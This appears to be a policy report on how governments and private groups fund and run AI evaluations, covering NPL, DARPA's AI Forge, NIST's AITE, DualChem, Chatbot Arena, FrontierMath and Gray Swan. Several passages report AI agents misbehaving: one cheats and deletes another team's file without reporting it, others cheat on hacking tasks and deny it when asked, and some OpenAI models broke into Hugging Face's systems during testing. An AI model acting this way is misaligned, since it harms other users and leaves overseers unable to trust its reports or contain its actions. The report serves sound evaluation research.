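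In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired NPL to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) values the contract at £10.5 million before tax, for four years from April 2026. That is about £2.6 million a year, equal to 4% of UK AISI's budget. NPL is to help create new AI testing tools faster and research performance measures, especially for highly capable systems. It is also to help companies develop assurance products, which give buyers evidence that a system works as intended, and to coordinate people working in these areas in Britain and abroad.

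DSIT chose NPL without inviting bids. Its stated legal justification was that technical reasons ruled out competition and there was no reasonable alternative. It published the notice giving this justification at 10:39 on 7 January and the award notice 31 minutes later, then had to wait eight working days before it could sign the contract. The justification is convincing for the basic science of measurement, since Britain has only one metrology institute. It is less convincing for building AI tests, which UK AISI and several British companies also do. One of those companies, Advai, had a speaker on the programme for the Centre's launch.

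The published performance indicators are easy to meet, and NPL could meet them all without producing one usable measure. Each year it must deliver at least three research outputs and three events or other outside engagements, plus a similar number of training or outreach events. It also needs at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. DSIT may supervise the work more closely than the notice suggests, and an adopted measure is too much to expect in the first year. By the fourth year, though, the number of regulators and buyers who use something the Centre made would be a much better indicator.

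Under the contract, NPL decides which traits to begin with. In September 2026 it opened a call for evidence to help it choose, according to Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*. It asked developers, buyers, regulators and researchers what they lacked, what obstacles they faced and where public support would help. This is a sensible way to avoid building a measure that nobody wants. But few loan applicants or hospital patients will fill in a form about testing infrastructure, so the Centre will hear little from them. Crick also noticed that the form had no separate category for the media, creative industries, sport or heritage, so people in those fields had to choose "Other".

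NPL scheduled the official launch for 10 November, seven months into the contract. The agenda in NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* included two short talks on measurement protocols, one called "From frameworks to protocols". For example, a framework might call for testing the port's ship classifier in foreseeable weather. A protocol would specify the visibility in metres below which the weather counts as fog, the number of photographs to take, the scoring rule and how to calculate the margin of error, so that a second laboratory could repeat the test.

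James Adams, the NPL scientist scheduled to give that talk, works on testing police face recognition for differences between groups. Face recognition would be a fairly easy place to start, because NIST's long series of tests offers a model. Other goals will be harder to turn into protocols. NPL has called for a shift from measuring models to measuring their effects in the real world, where the conditions a protocol must fix keep changing.

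The government also hopes that the Centre will speed up the adoption of AI. In NPL's announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that trusted tools would let businesses deploy AI with confidence. That will be true only if bad products fail the tests, so the Centre will probably have to give poor results to some of the companies it was set up to support.

### Research awards for universities

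AI Forge grew out of one sentence in the US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to work with NIST's AI centre and the National Science Foundation, and to lead a technology programme on interpretability, adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack) and control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set). NIST notes that the plan also told it to lead the science of measuring and evaluating AI models.

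In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies met to agree on what research was needed. On 1 June, DARPA published the outcome as 15 challenges, five in each of three subjects, which it plans to revisit every six months. DARPA argues that these problems need public money because they have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies neglect them.

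Companies helped to choose the problems. DARPA tells them that taking part will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. This creates a conflict of interest, because the companies' own systems will have to be verified. There are practical reasons to involve them, since they know a good deal about where their models fail, and university teams need access to large models and computing power. DARPA could reduce the conflict by asking independent evaluators to comment at each six-monthly revision.

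The first interpretability challenge is to find what causes a decision. Many current methods can only show that some feature mattered to it. DARPA wants methods that identify the internal mechanism behind a decision and predict how that mechanism will behave under stress, because an operator can test a prediction.

Another challenge concerns failures that appear only after many steps, when the investigator can't see inside the model. Suppose an agent that orders supplies pays an invoice twice at step 40 because it misread a date at step 3. The investigator has only a log of its actions. To support a claim about the cause, she would have to find the error at step 3, correct the date, rerun the task several times and see whether the double payment disappears.

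The remaining interpretability challenges are to produce explanations automatically, make agents' plans and memory traceable, and evaluate AI systems whose scientific work human experts cannot easily check. DARPA warns that automatic explanations can be "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much.

DARPA wants rigorous benchmarks to measure how well interpretability methods work, but none of the five challenges is to build one. The challenge with the closest title, on evaluation for scientific discovery, is about judging AI systems that do science. A team that develops explanations for agents will therefore have to find its own way to score the explanations, and other teams may score theirs differently. DARPA's earlier Explainable AI programme ended without comparable scores for much the same reason.

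Robustness does have a measurement challenge, "Credible Benchmarking for Adversarial Robustness". The other four deal with poisoned training data, attackers who learn from repeated attempts, groups of agents that include subverted members, and systems that keep learning after release. For the benchmarking challenge, DARPA wants results credible enough to support a decision to certify or deploy a system in a high-stakes setting. It suggests four kinds of work:

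- A formal classification of what attackers can do. Without one, a developer can truthfully report having tested a system "against attacks" after trying only the easy ones.
- Uniform metrics for performance under adaptive attack.
- Sets of benchmarks with realistic threat models. A threat model specifies what attackers want, know and can do. A smuggler who can repaint a hull but has never seen the port's software is a lesser threat than one who has a copy to practise on.
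- Testbeds that turn the discoveries of human attackers into standard tests that others can repeat.

A metric is hard to make uniform when the attack has to be adaptive. Using the same attack on every system makes the scores comparable, but a developer may have built a defence against exactly that attack. If each system instead faces an attack designed for it, one may score worse only because its attackers were more skilful.

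A possible compromise is to standardise the attackers' budget. For example, the same five experts could spend 40 hours and $10,000 of computing time on each system, and the score would be the share of their goals they achieved. The experts would improve with practice, so the tester would have to vary the order of the systems or use several teams. This would cost far more than running a library of known attacks, which is what GARD's testbed did.

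GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, explains in *About AI Forge* how universities get the money. A university submits a five-page abstract on one challenge to Riverside Research, the non-profit that administers the programme. A governing council invites some teams to present their ideas and then chooses the winners, who have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate it. The first round capped each budget at $1.5 million, plus cloud computing. Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software, had expected awards of $750,000 to $3 million.

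In late August 2026, the website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards since then.

A research call suits a trait that nobody yet knows how to test, but the agency can't be sure that anyone will build the test. Each university can submit only one abstract per round and chooses its own challenge, and researchers often get more credit for a new defence than for a new benchmark. The twelve-month awards also seem better suited to parts of the benchmarking challenge, such as classifying attacks, than to the whole of it, given that four years were not enough for the Explainable AI programme. Teams can apply again in later rounds, which DARPA expects about every six months.

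Winners are expected to share their work under permissive open-source licences. This suits software but is awkward for test data, because developers can train models on whatever a team publishes. If the team keeps some data back, someone has to look after that data when the award ends. NIST would be an obvious choice, since its AI centre, CAISI, is already a partner in AI Forge and NIST has a platform for blind tests.

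### Tests on contributed data

NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) platform in July 2026. NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider contributes a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and receives measurements of how leading models perform on it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST scores the models and plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty of its score.

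This could cost the port much less than commissioning a test from scratch. The port could contribute 5,000 unpublished photographs of ships in its own harbour, half taken in fog, with labels from the harbour master's records. Developers would get a score for each condition without seeing the pictures. The port would still decide what counts as fog, and any mistakes in its labels would make the scores less accurate. If 3% of the labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would score only 97%.

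AITE opened with three tests and the results of a single model. The tests are for models that handle both pictures and text, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists their subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. In the quantum test, for example, a model analyses images that concern quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons. The tests measure how well a model does a specialist's task, but don't directly measure robustness or interpretability. A model that reads one laboratory's images correctly may fail on images from another laboratory's instrument. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks while AITE has so few datasets and tasks.

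The subjects follow from letting data owners propose the tasks, because someone with unusual data mostly wants to know whether a model can do the work. Robustness could be added later through paired data, such as the port's clear and foggy photographs. Interpretability fits much less well, because the owner of a dataset has no answer key for why a model gave its answer.

NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases. It will first add a very small number of tests and models to practise working with outsiders, then add more varied tasks and scoring methods. In the third phase it wants to sharply increase the number of tests and models, and in the fourth to keep expanding the platform as needs change. The goal is hundreds of tests. The timing depends on NIST's capacity and on how many people take part.

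In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add. This is reasonable for a new platform, but it delays work on the traits that are hardest to measure. Participation is also voluntary, so a company that expects an embarrassing score can decline. This is less of a problem for leading open-source models, which NIST intends to cover.

### Joint research with a company

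Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a US agency and a company do research together. The agency can contribute staff, facilities and equipment, but can't pay the company. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, signed a CRADA in February 2025 with the body that later became CAISSI. The first benchmark from that agreement, DualChem, came out 20 months later.

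DualChem is a set of questions about chemistry that can serve either legitimate research or harm. Many safety tests use openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise, but a DualChem question might come from a graduate student whose experiment has failed or from someone trying to make a poison. Sehwag (2026) reports in *Introducing DualChem* that chemists wrote 600 such questions and experts with doctorates reviewed them. The questions cover designing, making and purifying molecules, and checking the product. Experts from CAISSI and elsewhere in government advised on the scope and on how to divide the subject into types of question.

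Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best reached about 67%. A chemistry department would want that model, but a security official would worry about it most, so Scale also examined whether models identified dangerous questions. They often identified a question as potentially dual-use and still gave a substantive answer. Their ratings of how serious a case was agreed only weakly with those of experts.

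Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% unaided and 48% with help from a language model. An average model scores close to 48% on its own, so the participants may mostly have passed on the model's answers. Answering questions is also easier than laboratory work. In the 2025 virology trial, where beginners had to carry out the procedures, those with language models did no better than those without. DualChem is therefore better evidence of how well models answer chemistry questions than of what a person could make with their help.

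The government contributed little to this benchmark beyond its experts' time. Scale, which sells products of this kind, gained an official partner. It wrote the questions, ran the models and published the findings. Scale also works for AI developers, and Meta, which trains its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. The findings are unflattering to developers, which is some reassurance, but a regulator who wanted to rely on DualChem should still get a copy of the questions and run them independently.

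### Prizes

A government can also offer a prize. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, paid $8.5 million to the three teams whose AI systems were best at finding and repairing flaws in software. The organisers planted flaws in real programs to score the entries. The prize therefore rewarded performance on a measure that DARPA had to build itself.

A prize for a new measure is harder to judge, because the judges need a way to compare tests. For robustness, they could prepare classifiers with known weaknesses and see which submitted test found the most weaknesses with the fewest false alarms. UK AISI's bounties for new tests of agents were a small step in this direction. A prize costs the government little if everyone fails, but because only winners are paid, it mainly attracts people who can afford to work unpaid. Nobody is in charge of the winning test once the prize money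 is gone.

### A speech test for ten accents, from start to finish

To illustrate what the money buys, suppose an ambulance service wants software that writes down an address while the caller is still speaking, but worries that it will do worse with some regional accents. This would be one of the easiest measures to commission, because the testing method is well known and Whittlestone and Clark used accents as an example of a missing dataset.

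The service first defines the trait as the share of calls in which the software gets the whole address right, because word error rate ignores which words matter. It then picks ten accents from the areas where its callers live. It assigns accents by where people grew up, which is easy to ask, and accepts that some speakers will have weak accents. For example, a linguist may no longer hear a Newcastle accent in someone who grew up there but has lived in London for thirty years.

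Before it sees any results, the service also writes down that it will reject any product whose score for one accent is more than 10 points below its overall score.

Next, the service searches for an existing test. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' speech recognition on interviews that linguists had recorded for other purposes. The average word error rate was 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Reusing existing recordings saves a lot of money, but the service finds none of people from its ten regions giving addresses over the phone. Mozilla's Common Voice, a large public collection, includes information about many speakers' accents, but developers can train on it.

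The search results also help the service choose a form of commission. If a university had suitable unpublished recordings, it could contribute them to a platform like AITE. A company with thousands of registered speakers could build the test jointly with the service, as long as it didn't also sell the software. A research call would waste time because there is no scientific problem to solve. The service has nothing to contribute and no suitable partner, so it pays a measurement laboratory to do all the work.

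The laboratory recruits 40 people from two regions for a pilot and has them phone in and read addresses from cards. The cards supply the ground truth, so nobody has to transcribe the recordings. But people read in a calm, even voice, unlike a caller whose father has just collapsed. For the main collection, participants will memorise the address and act out a short call.

The pilot also used addresses from each speaker's own region. People near Glasgow had to say "Milngavie", which locals pronounce roughly "mull-guy", while the others got "Station Road". A low score for Glasgow might have come from the place name rather than the accent, so in the main collection every group uses the same addresses, and a separate test covers difficult local names.

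The scoring program caused some of the errors in the pilot. It marked "14b St John's Street" wrong because the card said "14B Saint John's Street". Such faults are common enough that Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to automated evaluations, includes debugging in the process.

Now the laboratory has to decide how many recordings to collect. Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from testing a sample of calls instead of every possible call. If the software gets a share *p* of *n* independent recordings right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

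margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 600 recordings, the same number of items as in DualChem, and a score of 50%, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/600), or about 4 percentage points either way. A score of 50% gives the widest margin, so it is a cautious assumption for planning. Four points would be good enough for an overall score. But the service wants to compare ten accents, and 600 recordings leave only 60 for each:

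| Recordings per accent | Total | Margin for one accent | Margin for the gap between two accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 600 | ±12.7 points | ±17.9 points |
| 150 | 1,500 | ±8.0 points | ±11.3 points |
| 600 | 6,000 | ±4.0 points | ±5.7 points |

With 60 recordings per accent, the service's rule would be close to useless. If a product is equally good with all ten accents and gets half the addresses right, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one accent will score more than 10 points below the overall score. The service would then reject the product for a bias it doesn't have. With 600 recordings per accent, this would almost never happen. UK AISI calls uncertainty estimates critical to the statistical validity of an evaluation, and here, accounting for uncertainty means ordering ten times as many recordings.

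The formula also assumes that the recordings are independent, but recordings by the same person are not, because someone who mumbles will mumble in all of them. For *m* recordings per speaker, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between recordings by the same person. If *r* is 0.2, then 120 speakers with five recordings each give a margin of 5.4 points for an accent. Twelve speakers with 50 recordings each also produce 600 recordings, but the margin is about 13 points, no better than with 60 speakers who make one recording each. A buyer who specifies only the number of recordings may get the twelve speakers, because they are cheaper to recruit.

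The laboratory settles on 120 speakers per accent, or 1,200 people in total. Paying them £30 each costs £36,000, and finding them probably costs more. The laboratory asks them all for permission to use the recordings in tests now and to publish the recordings later, since tracing everyone in five years' time would be very difficult.

To validate the test, the laboratory has experienced emergency operators listen to the same recordings. If they get 97% of the addresses right for nine of the accents but 85% for the tenth, the laboratory should check the tenth accent's recordings for a fault, such as a bad phone line, before it blames any software. It then runs three products on the test and on several hundred real emergency calls whose addresses the service has confirmed. It is encouraging if the products rank in the same order both times, although three products would do so by chance one time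 in six. The gaps between accents should also be similar in the test and the real calls.

The laboratory publishes a few hundred recordings so that developers can check that their software works with the format. It holds back the rest as blind test data and runs products on its own computers where it can. Some companies offer speech recognition only as an online service, so they have to receive the recordings to transcribe them and could keep copies. A contract can forbid them to keep copies, but the laboratory also needs a reserve set, like TrojAI's holdout models, to check whether a product does suspiciously well on recordings it has already processed.

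Someone then has to maintain the test, because new housing estates bring new street names and people change phones. Each year the laboratory collects a new set of recordings and runs the same products on the old and new sets in the same week. If they average 80% on the old set and 76% on the new one, the new set is about 4 points harder. A product that scores 78% on the new set the following year would have scored roughly 82% on the old one. Without this comparison, the service couldn't tell whether a change in scores came from the software or from the recordings.

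The contract should also specify when to retire the test, for example when the leading products match experienced operators on every accent, or when test scores no longer agree with results on real calls. Either way, the service should expect to pay for a replacement eventually. Once the test is retired, the laboratory can publish the recordings of all speakers who consented, and developers can use them to train software that understands those accents better.

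## How private evaluation differs from public measurement, 2022 to 2026

An ambulance service looking for a speech test will mostly find ones made by companies, non-profits and universities. Most tests for language models also come from these groups. For example, OpenAI wrote GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and researchers at ETH Zurich wrote AgentDojo, a simulated workplace that NIST's testing centre later improved.

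### Who makes private tests

AI companies pay for and run tests of their own models, to which they have full access. They publish selected results, usually in a long document called a system card that comes out with the model, and outsiders can't tell what they have left out. Some of these documents are still candid. OpenAI disclosed in its report on GPT-4 that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the training data, as Gasser and colleagues recall. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos Preview that the model "saturates" many of the company's most objective tests, meaning that its scores are too close to the maximum to be informative.

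Companies also bring in outside firms to do evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of the company's evaluators. A contractor sees only what the client shows it and may publish only what the contract allows.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR rely heavily on donations. They usually publish their methods and conclusions, but they need the developer's permission to see anything that an ordinary customer can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found only a small number of specialised private evaluators and described evaluators as dependent on company goodwill.

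Industry consortia share the cost of evaluation among their members. MLCommons, whose members include companies and universities, released AILuminate, a safety test for chat models, in December 2024. The test has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones. MLCommons publishes grades for named models, including some made by its own members. The test requires little special access because it is run on finished systems.

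Academics depend on grants, often from governments, so their tests are private only in the sense that no agency ordered them. They tend to publish everything, including the questions, which makes their benchmarks easy to check but also to contaminate. Few academics can test unreleased models, and trying to get around a released model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of service. *Open-World Evaluations* therefore recommends that developers offer legal safe harbours to researchers who do this to test safety.

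### How much outsiders can see

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). That was too late to catch problems that arose inside the company, such as when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during OpenAI's internal testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for giving evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and says METR did the first such assessment in March 2026.

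In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that evaluators should keep full editorial control, and that AI companies should not own them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings. Accenture looks like a difficult case because it has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025.

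Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

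In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the existing rules on independence are far too weak. He found that the employment check in a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum misses recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers. The standard also lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in those companies, and it can't stop evaluators from worrying about whether they will be invited back.

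Public funding would end evaluators' reliance on donors, but they would still rely on developers for access to models. UK AISI and its American counterpart also test unreleased models by voluntary agreement, so they too could lose access after an unwelcome report. Only a legal right to test would remove that pressure.

### How good the tests are

The November 2025 review by Bean and colleagues is still the broadest check on language model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Besides the thin evidence of validity described at the start, they found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% included items partly because they were easy to get, and only about a third compared models with people.

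These percentages are rough because experts often disagreed about how to classify a paper. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also includes no papers after 2024 and leaves out tests that companies never published.

Bean and colleagues mostly recorded whether a benchmark's makers had argued for its validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how to calculate validity from the scores. Benchmarks for the same trait should agree with one another and agree less with benchmarks for other traits.

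Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had already made a comparison of this sort. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, including GSM8K, into one capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. On this measure, 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. For image classifiers, they used ordinary accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score. These are some of the results, with a high score always meaning a safer model:

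| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Robustness to difficult photographs | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Freedom from social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resistance to computer-generated attack text | −28.4% |
| PGD | Resistance to deliberately altered images | −41.8% |
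| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore engage in what they call safetywashing, which is training a bigger model and reporting its higher score as progress on safety without doing anything specifically for safety.

The two image tests show that "robustness" can refer to different things. A ministry that ranked classifiers by ImageNet-A would get almost the same list as if it had ranked them by ordinary accuracy, but it would get a very different list from a test with deliberate attacks.

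A high correlation with capability suggests that a benchmark's score would have risen anyway as models became more capable, which matters to someone deciding what to pay for. It doesn't prove that the benchmark is invalid, since a more capable model may really know more about moral norms. The weaker correlations are uncertain. With 26 models and no real relation, chance would produce a correlation beyond about 39% in either direction one time in 20, so the −28.4% could easily be noise. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may be different for current ones.

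Ren and colleagues left out transparency and trojans because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. Yet IARPA's TrojAI programme had been producing test models since 2020, so public funding for a measure evidently isn't enough to make researchers adopt it.

### Unequal access to a popular leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with a formula also used for ranking players in sports. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, the chance that A wins a vote is

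P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million Chatbot Arena contests among 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

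Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions tested are equally good. If each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way (a standard error of about 10), the highest of 27 scores will on average be about 20 points too high by chance alone.

To try this on the real leaderboard, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The team also simulated the benefit of private testing, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The real submissions are better evidence than the simulation, although there were only four.

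Developers also got very different amounts of data. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the visitors' requests, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When the team increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

Several members of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of their experience submitting models.

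The organisers, now called LMArena, rejected the conclusions. According to The Decoder, they defended private testing as a way to find the version people like best. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that fresh votes quickly remove the bias from choosing the best score. LMArena also promises to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, and to mark retired models clearly. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that the organisers had effectively retired, but only 47 on the official list.

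More votes remove the luck in a high score, as LMArena says, but not the advantage of 27 tries and much more data to learn from. LMArena became a company in 2025, so its independence now also depends on who its customers are.

### Who owned FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, the set of difficult maths problems that Krier and Wang present as an example for governments to follow. Epoch presented the problems as new and unpublished. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, and Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark for the first time.

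The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. More than 60 had contributed, and according to The Decoder, most had believed that only Epoch would use their work.

Epoch set out its terms with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role.

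Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied on LessWrong that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for openness. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, but critics wanted this in writing. They also pointed out that a developer can benefit without training on the problems. It can run every experimental model on them and keep the changes that raise the score, which a rival without the problems can't do.

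The set of 50 problems allows only a coarse check. If a model solves a quarter of them, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish 25% from the 2% that earlier models scored, but not to detect a modest exaggeration.

Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at the time that he believed OpenAI's score, though Epoch had not yet verified it. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and got about 10%. The earlier figure could still be accurate, because the released model was a different version and OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Buyers therefore have reason to wait for an independent test of the product on sale.

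Epoch had approached several other funders before its agreement with OpenAI. A LessWrong commenter estimated from job advertisements that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Even twice the top of that range would be less than the $5 million that Krier and Wang budget for each public evaluation. A government that paid for the problems could have owned them, kept all the solutions secret and given every developer the same access.

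### Gray Swan's cheating test

Gray Swan, the security company whose hijacking competition NIST's centre helped to analyse, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, on 1 December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company keeps the benchmark items private.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Each agent goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

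The score is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, it ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 8.0% and 18.6%, so the results are useful even to a buyer who has already chosen Google.

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. But GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, and it would be unwise to call it less honest than Astra based on only 25 scenarios. The average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happens in. A model could score 0.8% by cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, which would matter a lot to a customer whose work resembled that scenario.

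The tracker is a good example of how private teams can publish results faster. OpenAI released Astra on 17 November and Google released Neon the next day, and both had results on the tracker by early December. NIST's AITE platform opened with results for one model, and DualChem took 20 months. The comparison is slightly unfair to the public side, because running an existing test is much faster than building one, and Gray Swan had been collecting material for years.

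Gray Swan also has skills that an agency would struggle to hire. Since September 2024 it has run 19 public competitions and paid more than $1 million in prizes to people who attack AI models. The competitions have produced 8.5 million conversations with 147 models, and Gray Swan uses the attacks discovered in them for its own tests.

Gray Swan sells security products, so it gains customers when models look unsafe. On 2 December it added a result for a model running with its own product, Cygnet. A buyer who wants to know whether Cygnet works should have someone else run that test.

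Testers also disagree on what counts as cheating. In July 2026 UK AISI tested five models on hacking tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most would not admit to cheating when asked. The same month, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts at hacking tasks. NIST had earlier found it in 0.3% of the logs from one hacking benchmark, but the two figures count different things. Although four organisations have now measured cheating, an official who wants to forbid it in a contract still has no common definition to refer to.

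### Private and public work compared

| | Private evaluation | Public measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of trait | What customers, donors or developers will pay for | What a law or agency needs, if the government of the day allows it |
| Independence | Money or access often comes from the companies under test | Staff salaries don't, but governments want their own industry to do well |
| Access | Anything from a customer's account to that of an employee | Some models before release, and secret government information |
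| Speed | Often days or weeks for a new model | Often months or years for a new measure |
| Openness | Varies with the contract | Varies with the government |
| Upkeep | Lasts as long as customers or donors stay interested | Lasts as long as the budget, which for NIST's face tests has been over 20 years |
| Legal standing | None, unless a law or contract adopts the test | Still usually none, but officials can write a measure into rules |

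Public bodies are not clearly more open than private evaluators. TrojAI published thousands of models, but the US testing centre's reports on leading models stopped in June 2026. Even with its redactions, METR told the public more about Anthropic in November than the US centre did.

Private and public evaluators can each cover traits that the other leaves out. Gray Swan's tracker, for example, lists bias among its risk areas, while a ministry can no longer rely on NIST or UK AISI to measure bias in language models.

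Public status doesn't make companies act on a result either. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 179 findings of significant risk about particular models or developers. For 154 of these (86%), the company had published no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 findings, and only one case led to binding action. Companies may have fixed some problems quietly, so the study is better evidence of weak accountability than of neglect.

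### How to divide the work

Private control does the most harm when private teams define the trait and hold the blind test data. Private teams are best at building tests and running them on new models. A sensible division would therefore have a public body define the trait, own the blind data, publish the scoring rule, and pay private teams to write the items and run the tests. DualChem partly follows this division. FedScoop reports that the government chose the subject but Scale AI holds the questions.

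A public body can also adopt a private prototype, as NIST's centre did with AgentDojo. It could do something similar with a cheating test:

1. Write a definition of cheating that says, for example, whether deleting another team's file counts if the agent didn't know that anyone was using it.
2. Check whether the existing tests measure the same thing.
3. Commission new scenarios to that definition and keep them secret.
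4. Have two laboratories run the same models, and publish how far their scores differ.
5. Pay for new scenarios every year.

Suppose that Gray Swan, UK AISI and a university have each ranked the same 20 models from most to least honest. If the rankings have a correlation of 0.8 with one another and only 0.3 with general capability, the tests probably measure a common trait other than capability. If the correlations are 0.64 with one another and 0.8 with capability, capability alone could explain the agreement, because 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64. An official test of cheating built from those tests would then mostly reward the most capable models.

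Gasser and colleagues recommend several evaluators with different incentives, to make it harder for any one interest to capture the process. This gives governments a reason to repeat some private tests. If UK AISI ran Gray Swan's scenarios and got the same ranking, buyers would have much better reason to trust that ranking.

Building a rival version of the whole tracker would be a poor use of public money, because it would probably be slower and could drive out the original. Suppose a small company funds a free public tracker by selling private tests to 20 customers. If a ministry then offers similar tests for free and half the customers leave, the company may close the tracker.

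Publicly funded benchmarks for general ability in mathematics or programming would also mostly duplicate existing tests, because developers want those scores for advertising and will pay for the tests themselves. In these areas, the government could just buy a secret set of problems occasionally as a check.

Public money for neglected traits is much less likely to displace private evaluators. A hospital might want to know whether its AI still reads scans accurately after it buys a new scanner, but no single hospital would pay for test images from 50 hospitals, and the manufacturer may prefer not to know. Interpretability has even fewer private buyers. None of the nine risk areas on Gray Swan's tracker covers it, and customers have little reason to pay extra for correct explanations if they can't check them.
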